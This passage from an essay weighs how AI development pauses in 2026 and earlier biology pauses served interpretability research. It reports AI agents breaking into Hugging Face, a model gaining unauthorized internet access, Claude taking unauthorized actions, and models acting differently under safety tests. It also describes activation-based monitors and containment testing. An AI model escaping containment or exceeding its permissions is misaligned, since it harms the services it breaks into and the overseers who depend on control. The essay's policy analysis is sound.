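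Even within one model, a circuit may not explain a slightly different version of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each would therefore share about 46 to 80. In one case, a circuit made for a variant of a task reproduced 93 per cent of the model's behaviour on that variant, while the circuit that replaced it reproduced 39 per cent.

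Findings about simple components transfer better between models. A case study in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) matched attention heads that look back one word in models of the same design but different sizes and training runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task.

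Understanding gained from current models could carry over much less well after a major change of design. testingthewaters expects at least some of the recent work on neurons to apply directly to companies' unpublished models, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs replace looped transformers such as Astra.

Developers already rely on some carry-over from earlier models when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Both points are reasonable, and they show why knowing the share *s* from the invented example would be useful.

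Nobody seems to have measured *s*. The 54 and 102 per cent figures measure how well one tool works in another model, not how much of a full explanation remains true. A developer could estimate *s* by giving two teams the same new model and giving only one of them everything known about its predecessor. If that team needed four months to predict the model's behaviour to an agreed standard and the other needed ten, the earlier findings would have saved 60 per cent of the work.

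### People, computing power and access

Extra time is more useful when more people can use it. A law against training larger models would not by itself add to the 100 to 200 people that *Reverse engineering* counts in the field, because companies could move the idle staff to products. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, therefore favours a pause in which a company moves its capabilities researchers to alignment and product work. The company would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Irving admits that getting a company to promise this is hard, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

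Such a pause could quickly add capable people to interpretability research. Suppose a company has 50 interpretability researchers and 500 people working on capabilities (these numbers are also invented). Moving 100 people from capabilities to interpretability would triple the interpretability team. Many would need some training, but they already know how to run experiments on large models.

Governments could also fund more researchers without slowing AI development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes and tax credits, research agreements between companies and federal agencies, and a preference for interpretable systems when the government buys AI. Agencies would count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost, although the memo acknowledges that it is currently hard to rank systems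 by how well people understand them. It compares Amodei's 2025 forecast that the research would take five to ten years with estimates that human-level AI could arrive by 2027. To finish by 2027 through extra funding alone, the research would have had to go two and a half to five times as fast as he forecast, which seems unlikely when new researchers take years to train.

AI agents might relieve the shortage sooner. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had Claude Fable run six experiments on whether results from the Jacobian lens extend to open models. Elie is not an expert in the field and says the experiments would never have happened without the agent. But more experiments mean more results to check. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that the bottleneck moved that year from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan's partial solution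 is another agent that tests whether the work followed its plan, the results replicate and the findings generalise. A slowdown would give people more time for the checking that remains.

Only some kinds of interpretability research are limited by computing power. The comparison of 16 models took only about 30 hours of processor time, nearly all of it on a single graphics card. Training an NLA, which includes two copies of the model, takes much more. A halt in frontier training would free many chips, but a company might use them to serve customers unless the rules prevented it. A company could also give interpretability a larger share of its computing power without a halt. If that share were 2 per cent, doubling it would reduce what was left for everything else by only about 2 per cent.

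Slowing development would not give outsiders more access to models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release through an API, along with some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. An API normally lets people send prompts and read replies but not examine activations, so six more months of API access would not replace one month of access to activations. METR's separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

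Companies can grant that access without pausing, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Such access also avoids some of the security risk of sending a model's parameters to another organisation. However, a few evaluators with only weeks to study each new model would still be limited by time.

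### When a slowdown would teach the most

Because stronger models give researchers more to study, some people would rather pause later than now. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this the "surgical pause". On this view, if a pause can last only six months, it should come just before AI becomes dangerous, when the available models most resemble the dangerous ones.

Waiting for the right moment to pause makes sense in principle, but developers would have to recognise that moment, and they might miss it if capabilities change suddenly. They wouldn't have to guess if they took shorter pauses after each new generation of models. Researchers could study a stronger model each time, and developers could wait for the results before training the next one.

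How long each pause should be depends on how much of what researchers learned from earlier models still holds for the new one. In the invented example, they could finish studying each new model within Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period only if about 84 per cent of their earlier findings still held. If half did, they would need nine months.

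## What pauses have produced so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly for weeks rather than months. They used the time largely to contain and monitor their models, and seem to have spent hardly any of it studying how the models work. Biologists have paused work for longer, and those pauses mostly produced rules.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations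 continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence that its models were aligned.

Engineers used the time to isolate programs that run code written by models, and to prevent an agent that broke into one service from reaching the internet through it. Researchers also began applying alignment training at more stages, for example by training models to be more honest about what they had done.

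The part closest to interpretability was a new monitoring system. Detectors read a model's activations at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

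According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the monitoring would help it "understand what the model's actual goals are". That seems optimistic, because a detector can reliably pick up a hacking attempt without revealing what the model was trying to achieve, and the investigators still depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect its actual reasoning. OpenAI was mostly applying existing interpretability methods rather than developing new ones.

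OpenAI did learn more about what Astra could do. It had suspected since 7 August that the model was dangerously good at hacking, and by 1 September further tests had convinced it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This was important to know before release, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

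Later that month a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades made in August after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. People discovered this only after work had resumed. This is a general problem with pausing to improve containment, because nobody can fully test containment without running a capable model inside it.

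OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the company now continually tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break it. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

During the September halt, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Better interpretability would presumably help, but the guidelines cover what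 developers should do while they lack it.

On the same day, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

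Both pauses probably interrupted some work that could have improved understanding. The September halt covered evaluations as well as training. In August, many Astra jobs had not yet been moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of that work had stopped too.

### Anthropic's delays

In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as OpenAI had, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had slowed some work after incidents of its own.

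Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguard work. Product teams stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet security "exit criteria", which is better than setting a fixed number of weeks because a team that finds more problems than it expected gets more time.

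At the end of November Amodei announced a longer delay, with pretraining of Anthropic's next model moved from November to January, at least six weeks later. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also postponed the general release of new frontier models until its misuse detectors improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model until it could run more tests. Existing models stayed on sale, and smaller-scale research continued.

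The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. This list doesn't include interpretability, one of the four uses of extra time that Amodei had listed in September. Some of those working on monitoring or alignment may well use interpretability tools, and the interpretability team continues its work, but there is no public sign that the team has grown because of the delay. It is far too early to say what anyone has learned from the delay.

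Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, doesn't commit anyone to studying the model in the meantime.

### What critics and defenders make of this

Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls the standard that Anthropic wants other companies to copy "woefully inadequate" for future ones. Häggström objects that the promised 14-day waits are too short. They would add up to 84 days even if self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, which he considers an optimistic assumption.

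Others suspect that the companies were presenting a slowdown they couldn't avoid as a safety measure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that while Altman was discussing a safety pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that shortage gives up less by training less. But OpenAI says its August security work caused great cost and delay to its research, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain why it also stopped evaluations in September.

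Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have thought that avoiding a disaster was worth a six-week delay. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

Defenders can point out that these pauses happened, which many people had thought unlikely. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The pseudonymous commentator Roon welcomed this but wanted the next pause to come before an incident. Anthropic's November delay arguably did, if Amodei is right that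 nothing specific prompted it.

I find the defenders more convincing on security than on understanding.

The companies now have stricter isolation, faster ways to stop a run and written conditions for restarting work. None of them has published a finding about how a model works and credited it to a pause.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules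 from spreading.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

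So the scientists restarted mainly because they had agreed on containment, while they still knew little about the hazards. Some of the best evidence came later, from running one of the worrying experiments. In a high-security laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the live bacteria did not infect the mice.

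The second pause lasted three years. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. Surveillance and vaccine work could mostly continue, as could research funded by other countries or private sources.

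During the pause, the government commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits, about 1,000 pages long, from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The analysis helped identify which experiments were most worrying. But it mostly compared risks with one another, because there was too little data on how often people make mistakes in such laboratories to estimate how likely an accident was. In December 2017, after three years, the government adopted a review process for the riskiest projects and ended the pause.

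The comparison with AI is useful but has several limits. Berg and colleagues could describe the experiments they wanted to stop, whereas AI developers often don't know which abilities a training run will produce. The NIH could enforce its pause by withholding grants, but the leading AI companies raise their own money. Unlike a virus in a freezer, an AI model can help design its successor and can behave differently when it recognises a safety test. AI also has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, since a model that escapes with a copy of its parameters works as well outside the laboratory as inside it.

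### What could cancel the benefit

Better algorithms could weaken a pause while it is in force. Suppose a law bans training runs above a set amount of computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, a run at the limit could reach a level of ability that would have taken eight times as much computing power at the start. To hold ability steady, the government would have to cut the limit to an eighth over the same period, or restrict research on algorithms too.

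Developers could also catch up afterwards. Amodei says Anthropic's smaller-scale research will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of its delay. Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that more than 90 per cent of the delay disappears. Both may be right, because Amodei is talking about one model and Lifland about the arrival of dangerous AI.

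Catching up doesn't erase what researchers learned during a pause, but it leaves them less time with later models. Suppose a pause gives them *T* extra weeks with the newest model, and developers later recover a share *r* of that time by releasing the following models closer together. If a share *s* of what researchers learn about the current model still holds for the later ones, the net gain in useful study is roughly

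(*s* − *r*) × *T*

If a pause lasts six weeks, half the findings carry over, and developers recover a quarter of the time, researchers gain a week and a half. If developers recover three-quarters of the time instead, researchers lose a week and a half, even though the later models still arrive slightly later than they would have without the pause.

A more familiar problem is that competitors may not join a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all be better off cooperating but are each tempted not to. Altman has raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be hard to reach. Amodei responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, and that a company in the lead can spread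 them more effectively. Both companies have slowed down since August, which fits his view to some extent. But both companies' agents had also done things they shouldn't, so each company might have slowed down without the other's influence.

Even a company that joins might not comply. A large pretraining run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide. To check Anthropic's 14-day promise, an outsider would need to know when training finished, whether the model counts as advancing the frontier, and what every research team used it for. An inspector who could only count chips could not learn all this, but embedded evaluators might, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

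### What a pause for understanding would have to specify

The conditions for ending a pause largely determine what people do during it:

| Pause | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A policy for reviewing risky projects | US government |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
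| Anthropic, November 2026 | Enough progress on safety and security | Anthropic |

None of these conditions requires anyone to understand what worried them. Containment is usually quicker to achieve than understanding, so people who may choose either will tend to choose containment. That may be sensible for preventing an accident next month, but a pause meant to increase understanding would need different conditions.

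To help researchers understand AI, a pause would first have to keep the right models running. Researchers would need the newest model, its predecessors, and versions saved at different stages of training, which would let them watch a mechanism develop. They would also need a guaranteed share of the computing power that the pause frees. Secure places to run the models should be ready before the pause begins, or it will stop the research as well.

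The terms would also have to specify who gets access. If only the developer's staff can examine activations, the public has to trust the company that wants to restart development. Embedded evaluators could check the company's work, and outside researchers could study the models on its premises without removing the parameters. People who build models could join them, as long as their managers didn't call them back to development as soon as a competitor released something.

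Finally, the pause should end when researchers make a particular finding, and someone other than the developer should judge whether they have. One test could be the audit with a dozen planted problems, which auditors would pass by finding at least ten. If the problems are independent, auditors whose methods catch each one half the time would have about a 2 per cent chance of passing, while those whose methods catch nine in ten would have about an 89 per cent chance. Passing wouldn't show that auditors could find problems nobody had planted, so they should also have to predict the model's behaviour in new situations better than people who haven't looked inside it.

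Auditors should take the test when the pause begins and every few months afterwards, with new planted problems each time. If they find five problems at the start and ten after six months, the pause has probably helped. If they still find only five after a year, more of the same research is unlikely to be enough. Governments would then have to decide whether to fund a different approach, extend the pause for other reasons, or let development resume without the understanding they hoped for.
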